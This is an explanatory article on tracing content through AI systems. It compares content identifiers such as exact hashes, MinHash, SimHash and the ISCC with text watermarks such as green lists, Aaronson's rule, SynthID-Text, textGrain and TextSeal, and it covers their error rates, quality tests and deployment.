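# Content identifiers and output watermarks as ways of tracing material through AI systems

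## What it means to trace material through an AI system

Provenance is the record of where a piece of content came from and what has happened to it since. Generative AI, which produces text, images or sound from patterns learned in existing material, complicates that record because developers train models on very large collections of other people's work, and the models' output then circulates with everything else, sometimes into the next training collection. Two kinds of technique help to trace this material. One computes a short code, a *content identifier*, from an item and looks it up in a *registry*, a searchable store that links codes to statements about an item's author, date or licence. The other embeds a statistical pattern, a *generator watermark*, in a model's output as it is generated, and someone with the right key can detect the pattern later.

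Since 2 August 2026, the EU has required AI providers in its market to mark what their systems generate. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026), a law firm's summary, signatories to a Code of Practice on how to do this must in most cases combine at least two methods. They attach signed metadata to files that can hold it and embed an imperceptible watermark in everything except very short text. Content identifiers, or logs of past outputs, are optional. According to Information Age's *Anthropic's Claude to watermark AI-generated text*, Google was already watermarking most of the text its models write. Anthropic and OpenAI announced their own text watermarks between August and October 2026.

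In *AI Watermarking*, Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026) studied 49 American and European policy documents and note that people sometimes use "AI watermarking" to include metadata tags and software that guesses afterwards whether content is AI-generated. They use *watermarking* only for mechanisms that embed detectable patterns in AI-generated content, which is the more useful sense.

### The reporter's article

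Suppose a reporter at a regional newspaper publishes an article showing that the county water board skipped its lead tests for three years. A crawler, a program that copies web pages in bulk, collects the page, and an AI developer puts the text into a training set. The developer's chatbot, model A, later gives a resident an answer about the local water that the article has shaped. The resident rewords the answer and posts it in a neighbourhood newsletter. Another crawler collects the newsletter, and a second company includes the post in the training data for its own model, B.

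Four separate questions come up along the way, and evidence that settles one of them can leave the others open.

Most people who ask about provenance want to know who made an item. The reporter wrote the article, and model A produced the chatbot's answer at the resident's request. The newsletter post is harder to attribute because the wording is the resident's, the draft was model A's and the facts came from the reporter. A single yes or no about AI involvement would describe it poorly. *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* (2026) divides the question into whether someone may have used AI, whether anyone can verify the metadata, and how an author might declare what the AI contributed.

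Finding where copies of the article went means matching it against material held elsewhere. Copies may sit on the newspaper's site, on an aggregator's, in a web archive and in several crawls. They may also be in a training set, which outsiders usually cannot search. Finding the article in a public crawl does not prove that any developer trained on it, since developers filter and deduplicate what they collect.

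Whether model A's developer trained it on the article therefore needs separate evidence, either from the developer's records or from the model's behaviour, for example through a *membership test*. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to identify data, models and outputs, describes tests that look for signs of memorisation, such as a model assigning unusually high probability to a text. It notes that training on very similar text can confound these tests. If a rival newspaper ran a follow-up and the water board published its minutes, model A could describe the missing tests even if its developer never trained it on the reporter's article.

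*Output attribution* means identifying the sources that a particular answer depends on. Even if the developer admits that the article was in the training set, the resident's answer might rest on the rival's follow-up instead. A chatbot that searches the web could also read the article while composing its answer, without having been trained on it. *To Authenticity, and Beyond!* (Collomosse and Parsons, 2024) attempts output attribution for AI-generated images. It traces an image back to the model that made it and from there to the model's training data, and it proposes using image matching to identify and pay the owners of the training pictures responsible. A list of everything in the training set would not be enough for this, because the list is the same for every image the model makes.

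All four questions apply again at the last step, with the roles changed. The newsletter post that model B's developer collects is partly model A's work. Fábrega and colleagues list this kind of recursive training among the concerns that drive interest in tracing.

### What a match shows and what a mark shows

If the identifiers computed for a reporter's article and for a page on an aggregator's site match, the two contain the same text, or nearly the same, depending on the kind of identifier. The match doesn't show who wrote the text, because the aggregator can compute the same code from its own copy. Tracing the text to its origin requires a record that someone has linked to the code. NIST's *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), an overview by the US standards agency, describes how a user computes the code locally, looks it up in a trusted repository, and recovers any metadata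 that someone has already saved there under that code. If the article was never registered, the lookup returns nothing. Collomosse and Parsons point out that a viewer who finds an image without metadata cannot tell from this method alone whether the metadata was lost or never existed.

With a watermark, by contrast, someone who has model A's key can run the detector on the chatbot's answer and learn that model A probably took part in writing it. The detector gives the same result for a cake recipe that model A wrote that afternoon. The mark doesn't distinguish the two texts or record where either has been since. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) states that the mark carries no information about the user or the chat, that it cannot separate text Claude wrote from text Claude heavily edited, and that the key doesn't work for another company's model. The detector should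 find no mark in the reporter's article, but it would also find none in an essay by an unrelated chatbot.

Watermarks and content identifiers also differ in timing. Liu and colleagues contrast *keyed verification*, which relies on a signal planted in advance, with *similarity-based attribution*, which compares an item with reference material and needs no advance preparation. A planted signal is stronger evidence because it is deliberate, but someone must have planted it beforehand, whereas an investigator can compute an identifier today for an article from 2009.

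An image can hold more hidden data than text can. Collomosse and Parsons put typical image payloads on the order of a few hundred bits, enough for a serial number that points to a registry entry and so identifies one particular image. NIST observes that most text schemes carry no information beyond their own presence.

### Tokens, keys and hashes

A language model writes one *token* at a time. A token is a word or part of a word, and averages about three-quarters of an English word. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software around it picks one at random according to those probabilities. In Anthropic's example, a sentence begins "The weather today was cold and". "Overcast" and "grey" are both likely to come next, "sugary" is very unlikely, and a random number ordinarily settles the choice between the plausible words. A text watermark makes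 these choices depend on a secret.

A watermark's *key* is a secret string of data without which the pattern looks random. Digital signatures use keys in pairs. The signer creates the signature with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. Many watermarks use the same secret key for embedding and detecting, so publishing it could let others reproduce the mark. This is one reason providers are careful about who gets to run a detector.

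Content identifiers usually come from *hashing*, a computation that turns an item of any length into a short code. The same input always gives the same code. With an *exact hash*, any change to the input changes the code completely, so if the newspaper corrects a comma, the old and new versions of the article no longer match. A *similarity hash* gives nearly identical items nearly identical codes. A *semantic identifier* is based on a learned representation of meaning, so reworded versions should have similar identifiers. Exact hashes only need to be checked for equality, but with the other two methods somebody must decide how similar two identifiers have to be to count as a match, and that cut-off will sometimes give the wrong result.

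### Reading a detector's error rates

Watermark detection is a statistical test, and a made-up scheme shows how such a test works. Suppose that at every position the key splits the vocabulary into two halves and favours one of them. Unmarked text lands in the favoured half about as often as a fair coin lands heads. In a passage of 200 unmarked tokens the expected count is 100, and chance alone pushes it to 117 or higher in roughly one passage out of a hundred. A detector with its threshold at 117 therefore has a *false positive rate* of 1%: it wrongly reports a mark in 1% of unmarked texts. Now let the watermark raise the share of favoured tokens to 60%. Marked passages then average 120, and about 69% of them reach the threshold. That 69% is the *detection rate*. For passages of 400 tokens the 1% threshold moves to 224, marked passages average 240, and the detection rate climbs to about 95%.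 (The arithmetic treats tokens as independent, which is only roughly true of real text.)

OpenAI's results for its text watermark, textGrain, follow the same pattern. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that at a target false positive rate of 1%, the detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and about 95% of 400-token ones. For mathematics, where word choice is more constrained, OpenAI called the rates "substantially lower". A detection rate means little without the false positive rate, because a looser threshold flags more unmarked text along with more marked text. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend reporting detection at a fixed maximum false positive rate, and they apply the same two measures to similarity matching and to claims about models and training data.

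The chance that a flagged text is actually watermarked depends on how common watermarked text is in the collection, as well as on the detector's detection and false positive rates. Suppose 50 of 10,000 newsletter posts are watermarked. A detector with an 80% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate would flag 40 of those and about 100 of the rest, so fewer than three in ten flagged posts would be watermarked. If half the posts were watermarked, nearly all the flags would be correct.

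A negative result is even weaker evidence. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) describes a public tool for identifying the company's images that draws no definite conclusion when it finds neither metadata nor a watermark. The content may have been made before marking began, come from a product that does not mark its output, or have lost its metadata or watermark since it was generated.

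### Metadata, and how copying loses it

*Metadata* is descriptive information that accompanies an item, such as its author, its date, or the camera or program that made it. With *signed metadata*, the maker adds a digital signature that lets anyone detect later tampering with the content or the description. The main open standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), and camera makers, photo-editing software and AI companies use it. A signature proves who vouched for a statement, but not that the statement is true. For example, NIST describes a camera that signs a photograph that its own AI has already altered.

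Metadata is easily lost because it is stored alongside the content. Social media platforms often drop it on upload, a screenshot captures only the pixels, and converting a file to another format can break the link between the two. The problem is worse for text, since words copied from a web page into an email carry no metadata. The newspaper's page may name the reporter and the date in its code, but a crawler that extracts only the running text leaves both behind, and the resident who copies the chatbot's answer passes on only words. Puccetti (2026), in *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content*, a study for the European Commission, rates signed metadata as fully reliable against forgery but easy to remove and available only in richer formats such as PDF. Identifiers and watermarks both avoid the problem of lost metadata, since a user can compute an identifier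 afresh from any copy, and a watermark is in the words or pixels themselves.

### Two other things called "fingerprint"

Engineers often call a content identifier a fingerprint, and so does the European Code. AI researchers also use the word in two other senses, neither of which refers to a code for an item of content.

A *model fingerprint* identifies a model. Some methods compute it from the model's weights, the numbers set during training. Others send the model a few chosen prompts and compare its replies with those of known models. Liu and colleagues describe one such method, TRAP, which finds a string of text that makes the target model give a predetermined answer while other models answer differently. In the running example, this could reveal that model B is model A under a new brand name, but it would not help the reporter find copies of the article. The terms are inconsistent here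 as well. Liu and colleagues found that one paper calls a planted response to a secret trigger a fingerprint, while another calls much the same technique a watermark.

A *style classifier* guesses from the writing whether an AI produced it. Commercial services such as Pangram do this without a key, by looking for phrasing that chatbots overuse. OpenAI withdrew its own classifier in 2023 because of its low accuracy, according to Information Age, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says such detectors have had limited success. But Liu and colleagues cite work in which classifiers distinguished the GPT, Claude and Gemini families by word choice, even after rewriting and translation. *SynthID-Image* (2025), Google DeepMind's account of its image watermark, argues that even a reliable detector of AI content would not necessarily establish provenance. If a style classifier flagged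 the newsletter post, it would seem likely that the resident used a chatbot, but the reporter would be no closer to showing where the story came from.

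## The case for watermarking what models generate

A company knows when its own model is producing text, and the case for watermarking starts there. If the company puts a signal into the words as the model chooses them, nobody has to infer the text's origin from its style afterwards, as a style classifier does.

*From Forensics to Ecosystems* (Susser, Thickstun and Vidan, 2026) points out that watermarking changes the relationship between model developers and the people who check texts. Developers train models to produce output that is statistically indistinguishable from human work, so a classifier depends on imperfections that developers are trying to remove. With a watermark, the provider helps the checker. Marking text during generation also does less harm than adding a *post-hoc watermark* to existing text. An older method of hiding a signal replaces words with synonyms, and each replacement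 slightly changes the meaning.

The provider's certainty covers only the wording, not the source of the facts.

A text watermark is a pattern in the word choices, so unlike metadata, it stays with the text when someone copies it. Anthropic's help page *How Claude marks AI-generated content* adds that the watermark may persist through some editing.

Instead of watermarking, providers could keep a copy of everything their models write and search it on request. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, Google DeepMind's account of the text watermark in Gemini, object that this requires scale and coordination and means storing every conversation. A watermark detector needs only the text and the key. It doesn't run the language model, so a check takes little compute and outsiders don't need access to the model.

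The designer of a watermark can calculate its false positive rate. Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca*, which describes the French AI company's own watermark, illustrates this with coin tosses. Suppose a secret number determines a sequence of heads and tails that looks random to anyone without the number. Someone who has it can replay the sequence and compare it with a record of tosses. An ordinary coin has a 1 in 4,096 chance of matching twelve given tosses. Designers of style classifiers can't make this calculation, because nobody chose the patterns the classifiers look for and some people happen to write that way. Dathathri and colleagues cite evidence that classifiers may wrongly flag some groups, such as non-native speakers, more often than others.

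### Green lists

The scheme that Kirchenbauer and colleagues introduced in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) is a fuller version of the made-up scheme with a favoured half of the vocabulary. For each new token, the software does the following:

1. It combines the secret key with the token or tokens just written and uses the result to seed a random number generator.
2. It uses the generator to divide the vocabulary into a *green list*, which holds a share g of all tokens, and a *red list*, which holds the rest.
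3. It adds a fixed bonus, δ, to the model's raw score for every green token.
4. It turns the scores into probabilities and draws the next token as usual.

Adding δ to a token's raw score multiplies its weight in the draw by e^δ, or about 7.4 when δ is 2. If "overcast" and "grey" are equally likely and only "overcast" is green, the probability of "overcast" rises from 50% to 88%. The effect is much smaller when the model is nearly certain. In an example from Anthropic, a sentence about Isaac Newton's most famous work has reached the word "Principia", and only "Mathematica" can follow. If the model gives "Mathematica" a probability of 99.9% and the word is red, its probability falls only to about 99.3%, even if every other token is green.

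A simpler version forbids red tokens altogether. *Authorship and the Politics and Ethics of LLM Watermarks* (2024) explains that this hard rule can degrade text. If "Mathematica" were on the red list, for example, the model could not correctly write the title of Newton's *Principia Mathematica*. The bonus is a softer rule because it still allows red tokens.

The key also differs between variants. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) describes a variant whose secret key is a single green list used for the whole text. In the original scheme, the lists change with the preceding tokens, so a word that is green in one sentence may be red in the next.

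To check a text, the detector rebuilds each split from the key and the words on the page. It counts the green tokens, G, among all T tokens and computes

z = (G − gT) / √(Tg(1 − g))

The numerator is the number of green tokens beyond what chance predicts, and the denominator is the standard deviation of the green count in unmarked text. For a passage of 200 tokens with 130 green ones and g = 0.5, chance predicts 100, the standard deviation is √50, or about 7.07, and z is 30/7.07, or about 4.2. About one in 75,000 unmarked passages of that length would contain 130 or more green tokens. A 40-token passage with 26 green ones has the same 65% share, but z is only 1.9, and about one in 25 unmarked passages of that length would contain at least 26.

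*BiMark* (2025) notes that the two kinds of error have different sources. A provider can calculate the false positive rate from the score, because green tokens appear by chance at the same rate in any unmarked text. The rate of missed marks depends on how uncertain the model was when it wrote the passage, so the provider has to measure it for each subject.

Designers can strengthen the signal by making the green list smaller or δ larger. With δ at 2, Kirchenbauer and colleagues reached an average z above 5 in as few as 35 tokens, with the help of *beam search*, in which the software explores several continuations at once and keeps the best. But the bonus changes what the model writes. If the model gives one word a probability of 90% and the only alternative 10%, and each word has an even chance of being green, then with δ at 2 the first word's probability, averaged over all possible keys,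 falls to about 83%. Researchers call a watermark with this effect *distortionary*.

### Replacing the random number

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had already described a way to avoid this in 2022, while working at OpenAI, in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*. His method leaves the model's probabilities alone and replaces the random number that settles each choice with the output of a *pseudorandom function*. Such a function always returns the same number for the same input, but its results look random to anyone without the key. In *Theory and AI Alignment*, Aaronson describes this as substituting the function's output for some of the model's *entropy*, a measure of how uncertain a choice is. An even choice between two words has one bit of entropy, and a choice with a near-certain outcome has almost none.

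For each candidate token, the function turns the key, the last few tokens and the candidate into a number r between 0 and 1. The software writes the candidate with the largest r^(1/p), where p is the model's probability for that candidate. If "overcast" and "grey" both have p = 0.5, the exponent is 2 for each. With r = 0.9 for "overcast" and r = 0.4 for "grey", the scores are 0.81 and 0.16, so the software writes "overcast". If "Mathematica" has p = 0.99 and r = 0.4, and another word has p = 0.01 and r = 0.9, the scores are about 0.40 and 0.00003. The software writes "Mathematica" even though its r is lower, and the other word would have needed an r above 0.99 to be chosen.

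The exponent 1/p gives each token exactly probability p of having the highest score. For r drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the chance that r^(1/p) is below x is x^p. The other tokens have a combined probability of 1 − p, so the chance that all their scores are below x is x^(1−p). Multiplying this by the density of the token's own score, p·x^(p−1), gives p for every x. Integrating from 0 to 1 then gives p as the probability that the token has the highest score.

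*TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes a watermark that Meta built on this rule and the test for detecting it. The detector recomputes r for each token in the text and adds up −ln(1 − r). In unmarked text each token contributes 1 on average, and the total follows a gamma distribution, which gives the threshold for any chosen false positive rate. Marked text scores higher because the rule tends to select tokens with a large r. When the choice is between two equally likely tokens, the average contribution is 1.5, so 200 such choices would total about 300, compared with about 200 in unmarked text, a gap of seven standard deviations.

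The rule's drawback is that, with the same key, the same prompt always produces the same answer, word for word. A model can also get stuck in a loop, because a repeated phrase produces the same numbers again. TextSeal restores some variety by switching at random between two keys.

### Tournaments and entropy budgets

Google DeepMind's scheme, SynthID-Text, leaves part of the choice of each token random. The software hashes the last four tokens with the key to get a seed, which determines several scoring functions. Each function gives every token in the vocabulary a 0 or a 1. With three functions, for example, the software draws eight candidates from the model's ordinary probabilities, allowing repeats, and pairs them off. It keeps the candidate in each pair that scores higher under the first function, breaking ties at random. It then pairs the remaining four under the second function and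 the last two under the third. The final candidate becomes the next token.

Suppose "overcast" and "grey" each have a probability of 50%, and the function scores "overcast" 1 and "grey" 0. In a single round, two draws include at least one "overcast" three times out of four, so the software writes "overcast" 75% of the time. Over all seeds, the function gives "grey" the higher score just as often, so each word keeps its 50% probability. If all eight draws are the same word, such as "Mathematica", the tournament has no effect.

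The detector averages the scores of the tokens in the text. Unmarked text averages about 0.5, and marked text averages higher. Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds in their experiments. Each round uses up some of the available entropy, so later rounds add less and less evidence.

OpenAI's textGrain has an explicit setting for how much entropy the watermark removes. Fan (2026), in *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*, an interview for a Chinese science newspaper, reports a simplified example from Li Xiang, the first author of the textGrain paper. A model is about to describe the weather and gives "warm" and "cold" an even chance. Half of all keys raise "warm" to 70% and the other half lower it to 30%, so the two words remain equally likely when averaged over the keys. A 70/30 choice has 0.88 bits of entropy, compared with one bit for an even choice, so each key removes about 12% of the entropy, while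 Aaronson's rule removes all of it.

The real mechanism is more elaborate. As Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, describe it, the software uses the key to divide the vocabulary into blocks and to fill a table with random scores, one row per block and several columns. It then looks for the set of probabilities that favours high-scoring blocks as strongly as possible within two limits. Averaged over the columns, every block must keep the probability that the model gave it. And knowing the column may reduce the uncertainty about the block by no more than a fixed fraction β of the token's entropy:

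I(block; column) ≤ β · H(p)

Here, I is the average reduction in uncertainty and H(p) is the entropy of the model's choice. The software picks a column, draws a block using the probabilities in that column, and draws a token from the block in proportion to the model's own probabilities. If β were 0, the key would have no influence, so the text would carry no mark.

Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee prove that this construction is harder to detect than Aaronson's rule when the model is nearly certain of every word. They consider texts of n tokens in which the model's uncertainty at each token, meaning the probability of everything except its first choice, shrinks as n grows. If nobody edits the text, Aaronson's rule stays detectable as long as the uncertainty shrinks more slowly than 1/n. textGrain with a fixed number of columns needs it to shrink more slowly than 1/√n. They attribute the difference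 to the fixed columns rather than the budget itself, because they construct a toy scheme with the same entropy budget that remains detectable where textGrain does not. The result describes the limit as n grows, and on ordinary prose textGrain does about as well as its competitors.

### What "distortion-free" promises

Aaronson's rule, tournaments between pairs and textGrain all count as *distortion-free*. Dathathri and colleagues found several meanings of the term in use and ordered them from weak to strong. Under the weakest, each next token's probability, averaged over the random seeds, equals the probability the model gave it. A stronger meaning requires the same for a whole response, and the strongest requires it for several responses taken together.

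The weak version of the guarantee can fail over the length of a response. If the same four tokens occur twice, the software computes the same scores and leans towards the same next word both times, which an unmarked model would not do. SynthID-Text avoids this by sampling without the watermark whenever a context recurs within a response, which makes it distortion-free for single responses. Stronger guarantees can make the mark harder to detect and require more computation.

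All of these definitions allow a marked answer to have different words from an unmarked one. Anthropic compares its watermark to a game of Monopoly in which the players take their moves from the digits of pi instead of rolling a die. They will land on different squares than they would have with a die, but the game is just as random to them, and only someone who checks the moves against pi could tell the difference.

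The weaker definitions also allow a loss of variety between answers. Their guarantee is an average over many keys, but a provider may use one key for many answers, and under that key a given context always shifts word probabilities in the same way. Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that SynthID-Text, in the configuration they tested, somewhat reduces the differences between responses. A reader with one answer cannot see this, but someone who queries the model many times might. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) describes a statistical test for green-list marks that varies the opening of a text and the few tokens just before a chosen point, then measures how the probability of the next word shifts. If certain contexts lower a word's probability whatever the opening, and others never do, the model probably has a watermark. The test cannot distinguish a watermark from a model's own tendency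 to avoid a word in certain contexts.

Daring Fireball's blog post *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (2026) argues that a company corrupts text by steering its word choice, even imperceptibly. A watermarked answer may contain words the reader would not otherwise have seen. But without the watermark, an arbitrary random number would have determined those choices, so a distortion-free watermark has no original wording to corrupt. The objection is stronger against green lists, which change the odds of each word, and against any scheme that makes a service's answers more alike.

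### Text that leaves no choice

All of these schemes work by influencing a model's choices, and a lot of text leaves it few choices to make. Anthropic notes that there is one best token after "2 + 2 =", so the watermark has no effect there. The same is true of much computer code, which stops working if a model writes a different term. A model has more freedom in code comments, which are written for human readers, so those can carry the watermark. When Claude corrects only the grammar and punctuation of someone's draft, only the corrections can carry the watermark, and there may be too few for it to be detected.

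*HeavyWater and SimplexWater* (Tsur, Long and colleagues, 2025) singles out coding as a task where watermarking is particularly hard. On a poster about the same work, Tsur and colleagues report that near-forced choices are common, with one token having a probability above 0.5 in over 90% of a model's next-token choices. So even in ordinary prose, most of the watermark's signal comes from a minority of the words.

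By a rough calculation from Aaronson's rule, a marked token scores about 1.05 on average when the model gives one word a 99% probability and another 1%. That is 0.05 above the average for unmarked text, compared with 0.5 above when the two words are equally likely. Every token adds random noise to the total, whether or not it carries any signal, so a passage made up entirely of 99-to-1 choices would have to be about a hundred times as long as one made up of even choices to provide equally strong evidence.

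Detectors can recover part of the loss by giving more weight to positions where several tokens were plausible. TextSeal's detector can do this, but it has to estimate the entropy at each position by running a second, usually smaller language model over the text. That gives up some of the computational savings that make watermark detection attractive.

Better engineering can strengthen a watermark only up to a limit. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *TextSeal2*, Meta's account of the successor to TextSeal, prove that no distortion-free scheme can gain more evidence from a token than the entropy it removes. The available entropy may also shrink as models improve, which would weaken the watermark in an answer of a given length. Dathathri and colleagues observe that larger and more advanced models tend to be more certain of their next word, and that training a model on human ratings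 can narrow its choices further.

The same logic determines how much of the watermark ends up in human work. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) raises the worry that communications staff who use Claude to clean up, translate or format their own press releases would give them an AI signature. Light corrections should leave little trace, but a translation carries the full watermark because Claude chooses every word. If the reporter had Claude translate the water board story into Spanish, the detector would probably find a watermark in the Spanish version, even though the reporter did all the reporting and wrote the original.

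### Tests of quality and detection

Dathathri and colleagues ran the largest published quality test, using live Gemini traffic. Google sent a portion of users' requests to a watermarked version of the model and compared its thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with those for the unmarked model. Across nearly 20 million responses, the differences were not statistically significant. In a separate controlled study, people who compared marked and unmarked answers side by side saw no difference in quality.

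With that many responses, a drop in quality large enough for users to notice would very likely have shown up in the ratings. The design is less suited to detecting a loss of variety, because a person rating one answer cannot know whether other people asking the same question received something similar.

Other companies report similar results for their own schemes. Meta had people make 6,000 paired comparisons in five languages for TextSeal and found no perceptible difference, and the model's accuracy held up on 12 benchmarks. According to Fan, OpenAI found no practically meaningful loss on standard benchmarks with its Astra model. Mistral found no significant difference in quality or on tests of multi-step tasks. These companies were all testing their own products, but their results agree with each other and with the theory, which makes a large hidden loss of quality unlikely.

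The companies agree less about which scheme is easiest to detect, partly because of *speculative decoding*, a technique providers use to speed up their models. A small model drafts several tokens ahead, and the large model checks them and replaces the first one it rejects. The replacement has to follow a different probability distribution from the draft, and in many schemes it loses the watermark or carries one from a different key. Meta's researchers tested several schemes on an open model, Qwen3.5-9B, using 200-token answers and a false positive rate of 0.1%. They adjusted the settings so that the model's answers were about equally varied under each scheme.

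| Scheme | Answers detected, ordinary decoding | Answers detected, speculative decoding |
|---|---|---|
| SynthID-Text | 89% | 50% |
| textGrain | 89% | 67% |
| TextSeal | 81% | 71% |
| TextSeal2 | 91% | 89% |

With OpenAI's method for speculative decoding, textGrain reached 84%, but the model produced about 5% fewer tokens per round. DeepMind offers a similar choice between a fast version that may weaken the watermark and a slower one that preserves it. Meta ran its own implementations, so the results in the table are not measurements of Gemini or ChatGPT as users receive them.

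Mistral ranks its own Keyrings watermark ahead of comparable versions of SynthID-Text, textGrain and TextSeal2. Keyrings, which uses Aaronson's rule with a set of keys drawn at random for each request, was detectable in 91–95% of 256-token answers at the same false positive rate. According to Rijo, OpenAI found that textGrain matched or exceeded the alternatives it tried, though it published no figures for the comparison. The ranking is unsettled because each company's scheme led or tied in its own tests. The tests do suggest that a few hundred tokens of unedited, fairly free prose are usually enough for detection.

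### Who watermarks text

By December 2026, several of the largest providers had added text watermarks to their products or were adding them, largely because of the EU's marking rules.

| Provider | Watermark | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Google | SynthID-Text | Gemini |
| Anthropic | A version of SynthID-Text | Supported Claude models worldwide, including through AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry |
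| OpenAI | textGrain | ChatGPT and Codex for eligible users in the EU; optional for API customers anywhere, on selected models |
| Mistral | Keyrings | Announced on 2 December 2026 |

Some output can lack a watermark even when the provider has turned watermarking on. For six older Claude models, Anthropic warns that output may not reliably carry the watermark if a developer changes certain sampling settings, such as temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are.

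Anthropic marks text everywhere because it does not yet have a durable way to limit the mark to one region, while OpenAI started with the EU and, Rijo reports, wants to learn from real use before going further. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations. For now, the company lets only approved researchers and expert organisations run its detector.

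The deployed marks identify only a provider's model. Neither Anthropic's mark nor OpenAI's identifies the user or the conversation, and OpenAI's detector reports only whether it finds an OpenAI watermark. Researchers have designed *multi-bit* watermarks that hide a longer message in the text, but these companies have not adopted them for ordinary users.

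## The case for identifiers computed from the content itself

Material carries a watermark only if a provider chose to add one. The reporter's article about the water board, a photograph from 1905, and the output of a company that doesn't mark its text all lack one. Tracing such material has to start from the material itself. DW Innovation's *Why Content Needs a Fingerprint, Not Just a Watermark*, an article from the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle, makes this case for the International Standard Content Code (ISCC), a content identifier that became an ISO standard in 2024.

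When a platform strips a file's metadata on upload, the ISCC is unaffected because it isn't stored in the file. Anyone with a copy can calculate the code without a key or the maker's help, and the method works for both human work and machine output.

Nobody can delete an identifier that is computed from the content itself, but someone can change the content until its new identifier no longer resembles the old one. Even harmless changes, such as taking a screenshot of a photograph, usually produce a similar identifier rather than the same one. How much change an identifier can tolerate depends on the method used to compute it.

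The advocates also stand to benefit. DW Innovation complains that AI assistants answer questions with publishers' reporting while the publishers get nothing, and it wants broadcasters to be able to offer their archives to AI systems with licence terms attached. The article directs developers to rights-declaration services that a company called Liccium builds on the ISCC. The ISCC Foundation, a Dutch non-profit, maintains the standard as open-source software.

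Adobe, which runs its own matching system, has a different reason for using identifiers. Its image generator, Firefly, attaches signed metadata to pictures, but social media platforms remove it. Collomosse and Parsons, both of Adobe, report that the company computes an identifier for many millions of Firefly images a day so that it can recover the metadata.

These interests matter little for judging how the ISCC behaves, because anyone can run the published algorithms. They matter more for predictions that publishers and AI developers will adopt the surrounding services, since those predictions come largely from the people building the services.

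### Exact hashes

The strictest content identifier is an exact hash, computed by a *cryptographic hash function*. The widely used SHA-256 function returns a 256-bit code. ISO's *Information and documentation — International Standard Content Code (ISCC)* (2024) defines a cryptographic hash function as one for which it is computationally infeasible to find two inputs with the same output. If the newspaper's file and the aggregator's file have the same hash, the files are identical.

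Exact hashes are good for detecting tampering. A C2PA record always includes a hash of the image's pixels, so if a forger moves a genuine record to another picture, software can detect the mismatch.

Exact hashes are poor at finding copies for the same reason. Saving a photograph again at lower quality slightly changes many of its pixel values, and text copied from a web page picks up extra spaces or different quotation marks. Software can remove some of these differences before hashing by converting text to lower case and deleting spaces and punctuation. The water board article would then keep its hash after the newspaper corrected a comma, but not after it corrected a word.

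### Shared runs of words

To recognise a copy with a few changed words, software can break each text into short overlapping pieces and count how many pieces the two texts share. The sentence "the minister resigned on Monday after the vote" contains six runs of three words: "the minister resigned", "minister resigned on", "resigned on Monday", "on Monday after", "Monday after the" and "after the vote". If another version has "Tuesday" instead, the three runs that include the day change and the other three stay the same. The two sentences have nine distinct runs between them and share three. Their *Jaccard similarity*, the number of shared pieces divided by the number of distinct pieces in the two texts combined, is

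J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B| = 3/9 ≈ 0.33

The similarity depends heavily on the length of the runs. With single words it would be 6/8, and with runs of five words it would be zero, because every five-word run in the sentence includes the day. Short runs produce more coincidental overlap, since unrelated news stories share many words, while long runs miss copies that someone has lightly edited.

Changing one word lowers the similarity much less in a longer text. An 800-word article has 798 three-word runs, and replacing a word in the middle alters three of them, so the old and new versions are about 99% similar. Yet the new version might give the wrong day for a resignation. Jaccard similarity measures how much wording two texts share, so a high score doesn't show that they make the same claims. This helps the reporter, who wants to find copies, because an aggregator that gets the date wrong has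 still copied the article. A reader who wants to know whether a copy is faithful has to compare the texts.

Storing every run of every document would take a lot of space, and comparing the full lists would be slow. *MinHash* replaces each list with a short code from which software can estimate the similarity:

1. It applies a hash function to every run in the text, which gives each run an arbitrary-looking number.
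2. It keeps only the smallest number.
3. It repeats this with many different hash functions, say 256, and stores the 256 smallest numbers in order.
4. To compare two texts, it counts the positions at which their stored numbers agree.

The share of positions that agree estimates the Jaccard similarity. In the minister example, each of the nine distinct runs is equally likely to get the smallest number under a given hash function. Both sentences keep the same number only if the run with the smallest number is one of the three they share, which happens a third of the time. With 256 hash functions the estimate typically falls within about three percentage points of the true value, and with 64 functions within about six.

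Storing only one bit of each number makes the code even shorter. The bits of two different numbers match by chance half the time, so the minister sentences would agree on about two-thirds of their bits, and unrelated texts on about half.

Comparing whole documents can understate copying when an article appears inside a longer page. Suppose an aggregator pastes the reporter's complete 800-word article into a page that totals 4,000 words. The page contains every run in the article, but those runs make up only a fifth of the page's total, so the similarity is about 20%. Software can avoid this by dividing long documents into passages and computing a code for each one, but it then has to store many more codes.

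### SimHash

*SimHash* makes a short code from the same kind of pieces by taking a majority vote at each position of their hashes. Suppose a text has three pieces, with hashes of 1011, 1001 and 0011. Two of the three hashes have a 1 in the first position, none has a 1 in the second, two have a 1 in the third, and all three have a 1 in the fourth, so the code is 1011. If an editor rewrites the last piece and its hash becomes 0110, the majority at each position stays the same, so the code doesn't change.

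Software compares two such codes by counting the positions at which they differ, called the *Hamming distance*. Unrelated texts differ at about half the positions. For texts with pieces in common, each text can be treated as an arrow with a separate direction for every piece, and the share of differing positions is roughly the angle between the arrows divided by 180°. The two minister sentences have six runs each and share three, so the cosine of the angle is 3/6 and the angle is 60°. Roughly a third of the positions would differ, or around 20 in a 64-bit code.

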